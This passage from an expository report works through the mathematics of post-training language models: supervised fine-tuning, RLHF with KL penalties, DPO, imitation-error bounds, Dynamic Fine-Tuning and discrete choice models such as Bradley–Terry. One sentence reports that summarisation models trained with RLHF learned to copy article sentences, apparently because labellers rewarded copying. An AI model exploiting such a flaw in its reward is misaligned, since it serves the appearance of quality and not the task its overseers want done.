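# The mathematics of aligning language models with human feedback: supervised fine-tuning, RLHF, direct preference optimisation and inverse reinforcement learning

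## Language models as policies, and the two kinds of human data

A language model assigns probabilities to text. Developers first train it on a very large collection of documents to predict how each passage continues. This stage, called pretraining, produces a model that is good at continuing text but rather poor at doing what a user asks. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) illustrates this with the opening words of a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. The pretrained model Llama 3.1 405B named George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, internet gambling law and the numbering of calendar years. Tülu 3 405B, which had further training of the kind described below, named Bush, gave the dates of his two terms and stopped.

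Alignment, in the narrow technical sense, is this further training. Most of it uses one of three methods. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) raises the probability that the model assigns to example answers. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) first fits a second model, the reward model, to people's comparisons of answers. It then trains the language model to produce answers with high predicted reward while staying close to its starting version. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) fits the language model directly to the comparisons, as a classification problem, with no separate reward model.

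RLHF began outside language modelling. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained programs to play Atari games and move simulated robots by showing people pairs of one- to two-second video clips and asking which was better. About an hour of human time was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, a behaviour for which a reward is hard to write by hand. The basic method was older, and they presented their contribution as scaling it up.

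Two years later, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues applied the method to GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). With 5,000 comparisons they changed the style of its writing, and people preferred the fine-tuned model to the original 86% of the time. Summarising was harder, and after 60,000 comparisons the models mostly copied whole sentences from the article, perhaps because some labellers treated copying as a quick sign that a summary was accurate.

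*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) extended the method to general customer requests. It applied SFT, reward modelling and reinforcement learning in sequence to GPT-3 to produce InstructGPT. Labellers preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO and showed that, under certain assumptions, a single loss function could replace the reinforcement learning step. Its experiments used models of up to 6 billion parameters.

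All of this is still in use, but now alongside other methods. In the September 2026 version of his book, Lambert treats RLHF as one part of a longer process that also includes reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where the reward comes from checking whether an answer is right or wrong, as in mathematics. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) analyses the training of the open models Olmo 3 and Tülu 3, which went through SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

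### Tokens and the probability of a response

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. "Learning" might be one token or two, "learn" and "-ing". The set of all tokens is the model's vocabulary. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, and Llama 3's has about 128,000 (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026, *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*).

Write the prompt as x and the response as a sequence of tokens y = (y₁, …, yₘ). The model gives a probability for each possible next token, given the prompt and whatever part of the response already exists. The probability of the whole response is the product of these:

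π(y|x) = π(y₁|x) × π(y₂|x, y₁) × … × π(yₘ|x, y₁, …, yₘ₋₁)

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) uses the example prompt "The color of the sky". Suppose a model assigns probability 0.6 to "is", 0.5 to "blue" after it, and 0.9 to the special token that ends the response (the numbers are invented). Then the response "is blue" has probability 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.27. In practice one works with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum: −0.51 − 0.69 − 0.11 ≈ −1.31. All logarithms in this report are natural.

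The factorisation is just the chain rule of probability, so it assumes nothing about language. It lets us compute the exact probability of any given response, including one that a person wrote and the model would hardly ever produce. But we cannot enumerate all the responses. The continuations in the style experiments of Ziegler and colleagues were 24 tokens long, and with GPT-2's vocabulary there are about 10¹¹³ sequences of that length. Any formula that sums over all responses therefore cannot be computed directly, and much of the mathematics of alignment consists of ways to avoid computing such a sum.

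### One decision or many

In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. A language model fits this description in two ways.

The simpler view treats the prompt as the situation and the entire response as one action. The policy receives a prompt x and produces a response y, the response earns a reward r(x,y), and the episode ends. This is called a contextual bandit, after the "one-armed bandit" or slot machine. Each possible response is an arm to pull, and the prompt is the context. Ouyang and colleagues describe the setting in which they trained InstructGPT this way. The aim is a high expected reward, averaged over prompts and the policy's own responses.

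The other view treats generation one token at a time, as a Markov decision process, the standard model of a sequence of choices. The state is the text so far and the action is the next token. The transition, the rule that leads from one state to the next, appends the token to the text. It is therefore known in advance and involves no chance, which is unusual in reinforcement learning, where the designer of a robot or game-playing program often does not know the transitions. Sun and van der Schaar point out that the language case lacks a reward. The process of generating a reply provides no measure of its quality, so the reward has to come from data.

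| | Whole response | Token by token | Agent with tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | the prompt | the text so far | the state of the outside world, only partly visible |
| Action | a complete response | one token | text, or a call to a tool |
| What follows | the episode ends | the token joins the text | an uncertain result from outside |
| Reward | one number | usually one number, at the end | at the end, at steps on the way, or both |

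When a response involves no tool use, the two views describe the same problem. The transitions are deterministic, so the token choices fix the final text, and choosing tokens one at a time is equivalent to sampling the whole response with probability π(y|x). *REBEL* (2024) relies on this determinism to treat an entire sequence of actions as a single arm. If the reward depends only on the finished response, a policy has the same expected reward in both views.

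The choice still matters for algorithms. In *From r to Q*, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) observe that standard RLHF mixes the two views. It learns a reward for the whole response, then optimises the policy token by token, giving the learned reward only at the last token. They consider this a contradiction, and show that DPO, originally derived under the bandit view, can also be derived at the token level.

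The equivalence fails when the model acts on something outside its own text. After a search query, for example, the next state contains whatever the search engine returned, so the model's tokens alone no longer determine the text. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) uses this difference to separate preference training from the training of agents, which act over many steps under uncertainty. The standard derivations of RLHF and DPO apply to preference training, where the equivalence holds.

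### Demonstrations and comparisons

Zeng and colleagues illustrate the two kinds of data with a prompt from a student who asks how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. A demonstration is the prompt with one response to imitate, here advice to apologise, explain briefly and offer a new deadline. A preference is the prompt with two responses and a label showing which is preferred. Here the label favours the polite advice over a reply that tells the student to plead busyness and let the professor deal with it. Demonstration data consist of pairs (x, y), where x is the prompt and y the response, and preference data consist of triples (x, y_w, y_l), where y_w is the winning response and y_l the losing one.

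In this example the winning response is also the demonstration, but the two can differ. Labellers wrote the demonstrations for InstructGPT, while the responses they compared came from the models under training. Other datasets contain comparisons of responses from unrelated models. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from PRISM, a public collection of human feedback, in which someone asked for the name of the South African president. One model, Flan-T5-XXL, answered Jacob Zuma. GPT-4 answered Cyril Ramaphosa, with a warning that its information might be out of date, and won. Whose responses people compare matters a great deal, because a comparison gives direct information only about the two responses in it.

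It is often much easier to say which of two answers is better than to write an ideal one, as Liu and colleagues note. Christiano and colleagues point out that nobody can demonstrate the right movements for a robot with many joints and a very non-human body. Scoring is another option, but Ziegler and colleagues found in early experiments that people could not give consistent fine-grained scores. Comparisons are also quick to collect in bulk. Ouyang and colleagues had labellers rank 4 to 9 responses to a prompt at once. A ranking of K responses contains K(K−1)/2 comparisons, so each ranking gave 6 to 36. The study used demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts, rankings for 33,000, and another 31,000 prompts without human labels for reinforcement learning.

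A comparison label records only which response the labeller preferred, not how much better it was. The labels are also noisy. InstructGPT's labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. If all pairs were equally hard and the labellers judged independently, each would have picked the generally favoured response about 84% of the time (0.836² + 0.164² ≈ 0.726). Real pairs surely vary in difficulty, so this is only a rough guide to the amount of noise.

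Datasets have since grown, and "human feedback" has come to include labels that don't come from humans. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which follows the Olmo 3 procedure, uses 2.1 million demonstrations and 150,000 preference pairs. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes building pairs by matching a response with a deliberately worse one, on the theory that the gap in quality matters more than the quality of either response. A GPT model judged other Olmo 3 pairs. The loss functions are the same wherever a label came from, but a reward inferred from these labels describes the judge or the construction rule, and describes people's preferences only to the extent that they agree with it.

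### Likelihood and the logistic function

All three methods fit a model to data by maximum likelihood at some point, which means choosing the parameters under which the observed data are most probable. Say that 100 people compare the same two responses and 73 prefer the first. If each prefers it with probability p, independently, the log-likelihood is

73 log p + 27 log(1 − p)

This comes to −69.3 at p = 0.5, −58.3 at p = 0.73 and −69.9 at p = 0.9. The maximum is at p = 0.73, the observed share.

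A reward can be any number, whereas a probability has to lie between 0 and 1. The logistic function converts the one into the other:

σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The logistic function σ(z) rises from 0 to 1, with σ(0) = 0.5, σ(1) ≈ 0.73 and σ(2) ≈ 0.88, and has the symmetry σ(−z) = 1 − σ(z). The Bradley–Terry model, the usual assumption about comparisons, sets z equal to the difference between the two rewards. On that assumption, the 73 votes out of 100 correspond to a reward difference of about 1.

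### KL divergence, in both directions

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another:

D_KL(p‖q) = Σ p(y) log( p(y)/q(y) )

It is the average of the log-ratio over draws from p, the distribution that stands first. It is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise. It is not a distance in the ordinary sense, because the order matters. Take two possible responses, with p = (0.5, 0.5) and q = (0.9, 0.1):

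D_KL(p‖q) = 0.5 log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 log(0.5/0.1) ≈ 0.51

D_KL(q‖p) = 0.9 log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.37

If q gives the second response zero probability, D_KL(p‖q) is infinite, because p regularly produces a response that q never produces, while D_KL(q‖p) is only log 2 ≈ 0.69.

RLHF penalises D_KL(π‖π_ref), where π is the policy under training and π_ref is the reference policy, usually the model after SFT. With the arguments in this order, the penalty is large when the policy produces responses that the reference policy almost never gives, and fairly small when it gives up responses that the reference policy often gives. Imitating demonstrations corresponds to the opposite order, with the demonstrator first and the policy second, and the penalty is then large when the policy omits responses that the demonstrator gives. Zeng and colleagues call D_KL(π‖π_ref) the forward divergence,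 while many other writers call it the reverse divergence, so it is safer to write out the arguments.

### A running example

We can try every method on a small example with one prompt, the student's question, and three responses. A is the curt reply, B is a polite apology, and C is a polite apology with a new deadline. The reference policy gives them probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and their true rewards are 0, 1 and 2. The worst response is therefore the most likely, and the policy's expected reward is 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 0.7. No training method has access to the true rewards, only to demonstrations or comparisons. Under the Bradley–Terry model, C beats B 73% of the time and beats A 88% of the time.

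The weight on the KL penalty, β, is 1. A policy's penalised score is its expected reward minus β D_KL(π‖π_ref), and three simple policies show how the penalty works:

| Policy (A, B, C) | Expected reward | D_KL(π‖π_ref) | D_KL(π_ref‖π) | Penalised score, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) | 0.70 | 0 | 0 | 0.70 |
| Uniform (⅓, ⅓, ⅓) | 1.00 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.93 |
| Always C (0, 0, 1) | 2.00 | 1.61 | infinite | 0.39 |

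The policy that always gives the best response gets a lower score than the unchanged model because of the choice of β. At β = 0.1, the same policy scores 1.84, well above the other two.

In the example, we can set the three probabilities freely as long as they sum to 1. In a real model, the probabilities of all responses depend on the same parameters, so a training step that raises the probability of one response usually changes the probabilities of many others, including responses that are not in the data.

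## Supervised fine-tuning: maximum likelihood and imitation

For one demonstration, a prompt x with a response y of m tokens, the loss in SFT is the negative log-probability of the response, which splits into one term per token:

ℓ(x, y) = −log π(y|x) = −[log π(y₁|x) + log π(y₂|x, y₁) + … + log π(yₘ|x, y₁, …, yₘ₋₁)]

The SFT loss is the average of ℓ over the demonstrations. For the response "is blue" from the previous section, ℓ is about 1.31. Each term of ℓ is the loss of an ordinary classification problem in which the classes are the vocabulary tokens and the correct class is the demonstrator's next token. Pretraining uses the same loss on documents.

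During training, the model predicts each token from the preceding text of a demonstration, but in use it predicts from text it has generated itself. Most theoretical worries about SFT start from this difference.

SFT's advantages follow from the form of its loss. Wang, Salzmann and colleagues (2026) point out in *PriFT* that every token provides a signal, and that the model doesn't have to generate responses during training or use a reward model. Imitation also removes the need to explore, and Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, credit this with often making training much more stable than reinforcement learning. If a dataset contains only good answers, with no comparisons or scores, SFT is almost the only choice. The main expense is the data, since demonstrations typically cost more than comparisons, according to Zeng and colleagues.

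### The loss as a KL divergence

Let π_E(y|x) be the probability that the demonstrator, usually called the expert, answers x with y. With unlimited demonstrations, the average loss on the prompt x is −Σ π_E(y|x) log π(y|x), summed over all responses y. Adding and subtracting Σ π_E log π_E gives

−Σ π_E log π = −Σ π_E log π_E + Σ π_E log(π_E/π) = H(π_E) + D_KL(π_E‖π)

H(π_E) is the entropy of the expert, a measure of how much the expert's answers vary. It doesn't depend on the model's parameters, so minimising the SFT loss is equivalent to minimising D_KL(π_E‖π). The same holds when both are averaged over prompts.

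In the running example, suppose experts write C (the apology with a new deadline) 70% of the time and B (the plain apology) 30% of the time, and never write A. Starting from the probabilities (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), the loss is 1.49, of which 0.61 is entropy and 0.88 is KL divergence. Training can reduce only the KL divergence. If it reduces it to zero, the policy becomes (0, 0.3, 0.7) and its expected reward rises from 0.7 to 1.7. The policy still writes B 30% of the time because the experts did. The loss doesn't measure whether C is better than B, and if the experts had sometimes written A, the curt reply, the model would have learned that too.

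Real datasets often have a single response per prompt. The observed distribution of responses to each prompt then has zero entropy, and a model could bring the training loss to zero by memorising the responses. The model can learn about the variety of good answers only from responses to similar prompts, through parameters shared across prompts.

### An expert with two habits

If the model can match the expert exactly, both directions of the KL divergence are zero at the same policy, so minimising either gives the same optimum. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (2024) points out that the two directions typically lead to different solutions when the model cannot represent its target.

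An expert writes 49% of their emails with a formal greeting and a formal closing, 49% with a casual greeting and a casual closing, and 1% with each of the two mixed combinations. A toy model has to choose the greeting and the closing independently, so it cannot learn that they go together. Minimising D_KL(π_E‖π), as SFT does, gives the first policy in the table. Minimising D_KL(π‖π_E) gives the second, or the same policy with formal and casual swapped.

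| Toy model | D_KL(π_E‖π) | D_KL(π‖π_E) | Mixed emails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each part formal 50% of the time | 0.60 | 1.27 | 50% |
| Each part formal 97.6% of the time | 2.96 | 0.67 | 5% |

The first policy covers both of the expert's habits, so half of its emails are mixtures that the expert hardly ever writes. The second rarely uses the casual style and writes few mixtures. They differ because, as described in the previous section, D_KL(π_E‖π) penalises a model much more for omitting something the expert does than for adding something the expert doesn't. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) uses the standard names for the two behaviours, mass-covering and mode-seeking. *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2023) shows the same contrast by fitting a single bell curve to a distribution with two peaks. Minimising the KL divergence in one direction stretches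 the curve across both peaks, while minimising it in the other direction places the curve on one of them.

Zeng and colleagues note that mode-seeking can be preferable when one wants to imitate only some features of the demonstrations. Unlike SFT, however, it requires both fresh responses from the model during training and the log-ratio for those responses, which depends on the unknown probability that a human expert would have written each one.

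### Behaviour cloning and compounding errors

At the level of individual tokens, SFT trains a classifier to predict the expert's action (the next token) from the expert's state (the text so far). Roboticists call this behaviour cloning and have used it since the 1980s, for instance to teach cars to steer from recordings of human drivers.

Imitation also has a well-known problem with compounding errors. Suppose a model trained on recordings of a human driver drifts slightly towards the edge of the road, where the human never went. The recordings contain no example of how to get back, so the next error is more likely and probably larger. Similarly, a language model that makes a slip in the second line of a calculation has to continue from a line that no demonstrator would have written.

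Ross and Bagnell turned this into a bound in 2010. Suppose that a task has H steps, each worth at most one point, and that the expert always takes the same action in the same state. The learner errs with probability ε at each step, as measured on the expert's own states. The chance that its first error comes at step t is then at most ε. After that, the learner may be in unfamiliar territory, where its training guarantees nothing, and in the worst case it loses every remaining point. The expected loss is at most

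ε × [H + (H − 1) + … + 1] = εH(H + 1)/2

With ε = 0.001, the bound is about 5 points out of 100 for a task of 100 steps, and about 500 out of 1,000 for a task of 1,000 steps. Making a task ten times as long makes the bound a hundred times as large. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) states the result as min{H, εH²}, up to a constant, and attributes the square to the learner's inability to recover from mistakes.

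The bound is tight because a learner can do this badly on some tasks, including some with only three states. The classical remedy, used by the DAgger algorithm, is to let the learner act and ask the expert what to do in the states the learner reaches. For a language model, this would mean having people continue the model's own half-finished answers, which is a much more demanding way to collect data. Some researchers, including Yann LeCun, have suggested that compounding error is a fundamental limit of models that predict one token at a time.

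### When the log loss avoids the growth

Foster and colleagues argue that the squared response length in Ross and Bagnell's bound comes largely from how that analysis counts errors, since it starts from the average error per step. But the log loss of a response is the sum of the losses on its tokens, so minimising it is maximum likelihood estimation for whole responses. Standard statistical results then bound the distance between the model's distribution over whole responses and the expert's.

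For an expert who always gives the same answer, the rest of the argument is short. Consider the probability that the model departs from the expert anywhere in the response. Up to the first departure the two have written identical text, so this probability is the same whichever of them is doing the writing. A response without a departure earns what the expert's earns. A response with one loses at most R, the largest total reward available. With probability at least 1 − δ, this gives

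J(π_E) − J(π) ≤ 8R log(2|Π|/δ)/n

Here J is expected reward, n is the number of demonstrations, and |Π| is the number of candidate policies (assumed finite for simplicity). If R = 1 and log(2|Π|/δ) = 10, then with 1,000 demonstrations the bound on the shortfall is 0.08, whether the responses have 100 tokens or 10,000.

The formula does not contain H, but the error can still depend on H if any of three assumptions fails. First, the set Π must contain the expert. Second, the size of Π must not grow with the length of the response. This is plausible for transformers because they use the same parameters at every position, but not if longer tasks need a more complex policy. Third, the total reward must stay bounded as responses get longer. It does if the only reward is a single mark for a correct answer, but if every step earns up to one point, so that R = H, the bound grows in proportion to length.

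The expert's consistency also matters, and people don't always answer the same question the same way. When the expert's answers vary, the shortfall in general shrinks only as 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many demonstrations instead of twice as many. If the total reward is bounded, the number of demonstrations needed still doesn't depend explicitly on length. If each step can earn up to one point, that number can again grow with H², and Foster and colleagues prove that no imitation algorithm avoids this growth in general, even one that can question the expert.

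Their experiments mostly agree with the theory. In a simulated walking task and an Atari game, with episodes of 50 to 500 steps, the gap between imitator and expert stayed about the same or shrank as episodes got longer. But in the test closest to language, where a small GPT-2 model learned to close sequences of brackets in the right order, the gap grew with length when the number of demonstrations was fixed. Foster and colleagues attribute this to longer sequences needing a more complex policy, and they found that the norms of the expert's weights also grew with length. This explanation is reasonable, but weight norms are only a rough proxy for complexity.

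The assumption that Π contains the expert is probably the most fragile one for language, where the expert is a crowd of people and the model is a neural network of limited size. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, study what happens without it. They construct cases where some available model is within a small error of the expert, yet minimising the log loss selects a model whose error is larger by a factor proportional to H. Changing the loss doesn't remove the problem, because they show that any objective that sums a loss over tokens can suffer a factor of this order. A different estimator avoids it in principle but is impractical to compute. (Where actions are continuous, as in robotics, the growth can even be exponential in H, according to *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025).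 Tokens are discrete.)

The formula also assumes that training finds the minimum of the loss, which nobody can guarantee for a neural network. Zeng and colleagues write that they know of no studies of how such optimisation errors affect performance, but Foster and colleagues give a bound. If the training loss is within ε_opt of its minimum, the shortfall grows only by an amount proportional to R × ε_opt, with no factor of H. However, ε_opt is the excess loss per response. An excess of 0.001 per token adds up to 0.1 over 100 tokens and 1 over 1,000, and an excess of 1 makes the bound useless when R = 1. The bound shows that small optimisation errors do little harm, but the errors in real training runs may not be small in this sense, and they are hard to measure because the minimum is unknown.

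### The gradient as a policy gradient

SFT can also be written in the form of reinforcement learning. When a policy π learns from rewards for its own responses, the gradient of its expected reward is called the policy gradient. It equals the average of r(x,y) ∇log π(y|x) over responses y drawn from π, where ∇ is the derivative with respect to the policy's parameters.

Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, rewrite the SFT gradient to match. Let y* be the demonstrated response. Multiplying and dividing by π gives

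∇log π(y*|x) = Σ π(y|x) × (1[y = y*]/π(y|x)) × ∇log π(y|x)

where the sum runs over all responses and 1[y = y*] is 1 for the demonstrated response and 0 for every other. So SFT follows a policy gradient in which the demonstrated answer earns a reward of 1, divided by the model's probability of giving it. In the running example, with C as the demonstration, the model would produce C 20% of the time and receive a reward of 5 for it.

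With a plain reward of 1, a model learns almost nothing from an answer that it would produce once in a million attempts. Dividing by the probability removes this obstacle, which is how SFT can teach a model something that it would never have found by itself. (Others read a reward out of SFT in a different way: Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Imitation*, derive it as a special case of inverse reinforcement learning.)

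Wu and colleagues argue that the division is a defect because it makes gradients excessively large when the demonstrated answer is improbable, which harms generalisation. Gan, Pan and colleagues (2026) make a similar argument in *GFT* and limit the weights. The identity alone does not establish this, because SFT never samples from the model, and in the sum above the factor 1/π cancels π exactly. A language model computes its probabilities from a raw score for each token, called a logit, and the derivative of log p with respect to the demonstrated token's logit is 1 − p, which never exceeds 1. This derivative is still largest for the tokens to which the model gives the lowest probability.

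### Dynamic Fine-Tuning

The remedy that Wu and colleagues propose, Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT), changes one line of code. It multiplies each token's loss by p, the model's current probability of that token, and treats this multiplier as a constant when computing the gradient. The push on the demonstrated token's logit falls from 1 − p to p(1 − p):

| Probability of the demonstrated token | Push under SFT | Push under DFT |
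|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.09 |

DFT therefore gives almost no weight to tokens that the model considers very unlikely. Since p ∇log p = ∇p, DFT maximises the sum of the token probabilities, whereas SFT maximises the sum of their logarithms, so training no longer corresponds to minimising D_KL(π_E‖π). If we treat each response in the running example as a single token, the optimal policy under DFT always writes C, the experts' most common answer, while SFT reproduces their 70–30 split. Here that raises the expected reward from 1.7 to 2, but only because C is also the best answer.

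Wu and colleagues fine-tuned five models on 100,000 worked mathematics problems and tested them on five mathematics benchmarks, averaging over 16 attempts. They also ran smaller experiments on code and on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions. Some of the results, as percentages correct:

| Model and test | Before | SFT | DFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, mathematics | 15.92 | 18.01 | 31.58 |
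| Llama 3.1 8B, mathematics | 1.00 | 6.33 | 11.02 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, mathematics | 1.19 | 3.24 | 4.65 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, code | 57.76 | 57.62 | 62.30 |
| Natural Questions | 31.24 | 36.62 | 30.14 |

In mathematics, DFT's lead over SFT was largest for models that already had specialised mathematical training. On factual questions, DFT made the model slightly worse, while SFT improved it. Both results fit the table of pushes, since DFT strengthens answers to which the model already gives moderate probability and does little to teach it new facts. Wu and colleagues draw the same conclusion about facts and recommend ordinary SFT for teaching them.

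Later tests support a narrower version of the claim. In a controlled synthetic setting, *Data Difficulty and the Generalization–Extrapolation Tradeoff in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that DFT had a smaller gap between training and test performance than SFT, but a limited ability to fit highly complex data. DFT takes its token weights from the model being trained, so a token that starts out likely gets a larger weight, which makes it more likely still and increases its weight again. Wang and colleagues instead took the weights from a frozen copy of the original model. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, this one change raised the share of problems solved at least once in 16 attempts by 14.76 percentage points, which suggests that DFT's feedback loop had removed much of the variety in the model's answers.

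Another of their experiments bears on the original diagnosis that improbable tokens are the main source of harm in SFT. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 10,000 medical exam questions. Ordinary SFT raised its average accuracy on three medical benchmarks from 31.40% to 33.37%. Training only on the half of the tokens to which the current model gave the highest probability lowered accuracy to 27.32%, while training only on the other half raised it to 33.78%. If the diagnosis were right, training on the more likely half should have given the higher accuracy. However, the experiment used one model and a small dataset, and Wang and colleagues note that reweighting can do worse than plain SFT in such a setting.

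## Discrete choice models: inferring utility from noisy choices

To learn a reward from comparisons, we need an assumption about how people's preferences lead to their choices. The usual assumption is much older than language models. Psychologists developed it to grade things like handwriting, and economists developed it to predict things like whether people would travel by car or bus. Reward in the RLHF literature is what economists call utility.

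People choose inconsistently. A labeller may prefer C (the apology with a new deadline) to B (the plain apology) on Monday and reverse that choice on Tuesday. The simplest assumption, that each option has a fixed utility and people always choose the option with the highest, therefore fails.

### Utility plus noise

The psychologist Thurstone showed how to use this inconsistency for measurement in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927). The quality an observer perceives in a specimen of handwriting varies around a typical value from one look to the next. When comparing two specimens, the observer prefers whichever seems better at that moment. This variation often reverses the verdict if the specimens are close in quality, but rarely does if they are far apart. The share of verdicts each way therefore measures the distance between the specimens, whereas a perfectly consistent observer's verdicts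 would show only which is better.

In the notation of RLHF, the observer perceives a utility u = r(x,y) + ε, where r is fixed and ε is random noise. Thurstone took the noise to follow a normal distribution. His law for two responses with rewards r and r' is

r − r' = z √(s² + s'² − 2ρss')

where s and s' are the standard deviations of the two noise terms, ρ is the correlation between them, and z converts the observed share into standard deviations (0 for 50%, 0.62 for 73%). With s = s' = 1 and ρ = 0, the right-hand side is 1.41z, so a share of 73% corresponds to a distance of 0.87. The correlation allows for influences on both judgements at once. An observer in a generous mood, for example, overrates both specimens. Thurstone thought that for complex specimens such as handwriting one could safely set ρ to zero.

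The noise can also represent differences between people. McFadden (1976), in *Quantal Choice Analysis*, notes that a person who draws a new utility function on each occasion is formally equivalent to a population of people with different but fixed utilities, each of whom chooses once. Comparisons from many labellers contain both kinds of variation. Thurstone was more cautious about groups, and applied his law to them only if they were not split by prejudices for or against particular features. (Groups who disagree systematically cause trouble for any single reward.)

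This approach, known as random utility, limits how often people can choose one option over another. McFadden gives a general test, which is easy to see with three options. A person's utilities at any given moment put the options in some order, and any order satisfies at most two of "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A". The shares of choices that match each of these three preferences can therefore add up to at most 2. If each share were 70%, the total would be 2.1, and no distribution of noise could explain it.

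### Bradley and Terry, then Luce

Zermelo had proposed another formula for rating chess players in 1928, and Bradley and Terry rediscovered it independently in 1952, according to Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*. Each item has a positive strength v, and the first of two items wins with probability

v/(v + v')

An item three times as strong as its opponent thus wins three quarters of the time. Setting v = eʳ turns the win probability into σ(r − r'), the form used in RLHF. The Bradley–Terry model has one parameter per item and requires no account of the observer's mental process.

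Luce extended the idea from pairs to larger menus in 1959. Under his choice axiom, removing options from a menu leaves the ratios between the remaining options' shares unchanged, so their new shares are the old ones rescaled to add up to 1. Suppose people offered A, B and C choose them 9%, 24% and 67% of the time. If C becomes unavailable, they should still choose A and B in the ratio 9 to 24, or about 27% and 73% of the time.

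Let an option's strength v be its share of choices when every option is available. By the axiom, its share in any smaller menu is v divided by the sum of the strengths in that menu. For a menu of two, this is the Bradley–Terry model.

### Why Gumbel noise gives the logistic function

Thurstone's model explains why choices vary, but it has no simple formula for choice probabilities when there are more than two options. Luce's model provides one, without explaining the choices in terms of utility. Block and Marschak connected the two models in 1960 by proving that some random utility model can generate any set of choice probabilities that satisfies Luce's axiom, though their proof did not construct one.

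The economist McFadden turned this into a practical method in *Conditional Logit Analysis of Qualitative Choice Behavior* (1972), a working paper published as a book chapter in 1974. The method treats utility as a function of measured attributes, such as cost and travel time, and estimates their weights from people's choices by maximum likelihood. McFadden also showed that if the noise terms are independent and have the same distribution, Luce's formula holds for all menus if and only if that distribution is the Gumbel distribution (which he calls Weibull in his 1976 survey).

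A standard Gumbel variable ε is at most t with probability exp(−e⁻ᵗ). Its density is e⁻ᵗ exp(−e⁻ᵗ), a bell-like curve with a longer right tail.

1. Response y beats y' when r + ε > r' + ε', that is, when ε' < ε + d, where d = r − r'.

2. If ε has the value t, this happens with probability exp(−e^−(t+d)) = exp(−e⁻ᵗe⁻ᵈ).

3. Averaging over all values of t, weighted by the density of ε, gives

P(y beats y') = ∫ exp(−e⁻ᵗe⁻ᵈ) e⁻ᵗ exp(−e⁻ᵗ) dt

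4. Substituting q = e⁻ᵗ, which runs from 0 to infinity, gives

P(y beats y') = ∫ exp(−q(1 + e⁻ᵈ)) dq = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ) = σ(r − r')

So the difference ε' − ε follows the logistic distribution, which yields the Bradley–Terry formula. In the running example, this formula gives C a win probability of 0.731 against B and 0.881 against A.

Gumbel noise has a loose psychological justification. Hamilton and colleagues describe a model in which a sensation combines many small stimuli. The noise is approximately normal if the sensation is the average of those stimuli, and often approximately Gumbel if it is their maximum. Nobody has shown that people judge chatbot answers by a maximum of small stimuli, and the Gumbel distribution is attractive mainly because the integral has a simple answer.

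### More than two options, and rankings

With more options, the chosen response must beat all the others at once. Given ε = t, the probabilities of beating each of them multiply, because the noise terms are independent. The same substitution then gives the multinomial logit model, which is Luce's formula again:

P(y chosen) = exp r(x,y) / Σ exp r(x,y')

The sum runs over every response on the menu. For A, B and C the strengths are 1, 2.72 and 7.39, so the shares are 9.0%, 24.5% and 66.5%. A language model turns its logits into token probabilities with the same formula, called softmax.

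The Plackett–Luce model extends this to rankings by treating a ranking as a series of choices. The person picks the best response, then the best of those left, and so on. For a ranking y₁, …, y_K from best to worst, Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, give the probability as a product over the positions i = 1, …, K:

P(ranking) = Π exp r(x,yᵢ) / [exp r(x,yᵢ) + … + exp r(x,y_K)]

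The ranking C, B, A has probability 0.665 × 0.731 × 1 = 0.486. C also comes ahead of B in the rankings C, A, B (0.179) and A, C, B (0.066). Together the three rankings have probability 0.731, which is exactly the probability that Bradley–Terry gives for C being chosen over B in a direct comparison.

Pairwise comparisons alone cannot establish that the noise is Gumbel. Hamilton and colleagues include a derivation in which each item's perceived strength follows an exponential distribution with mean v. Taking logarithms turns this into a model with Gumbel noise reflected left to right, which gives the same Bradley–Terry probabilities. But in a choice among A, B and C, C's share is 70.2% under reflected noise and 66.5% under Gumbel noise, so even exact probabilities for every pair would not determine the probabilities for a choice among three items.

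### The many routes to Bradley–Terry

Hamilton and colleagues collect more than twenty ways to arrive at the Bradley–Terry model, including some from sport and playground games. Several start from assumptions quite unlike random utility:

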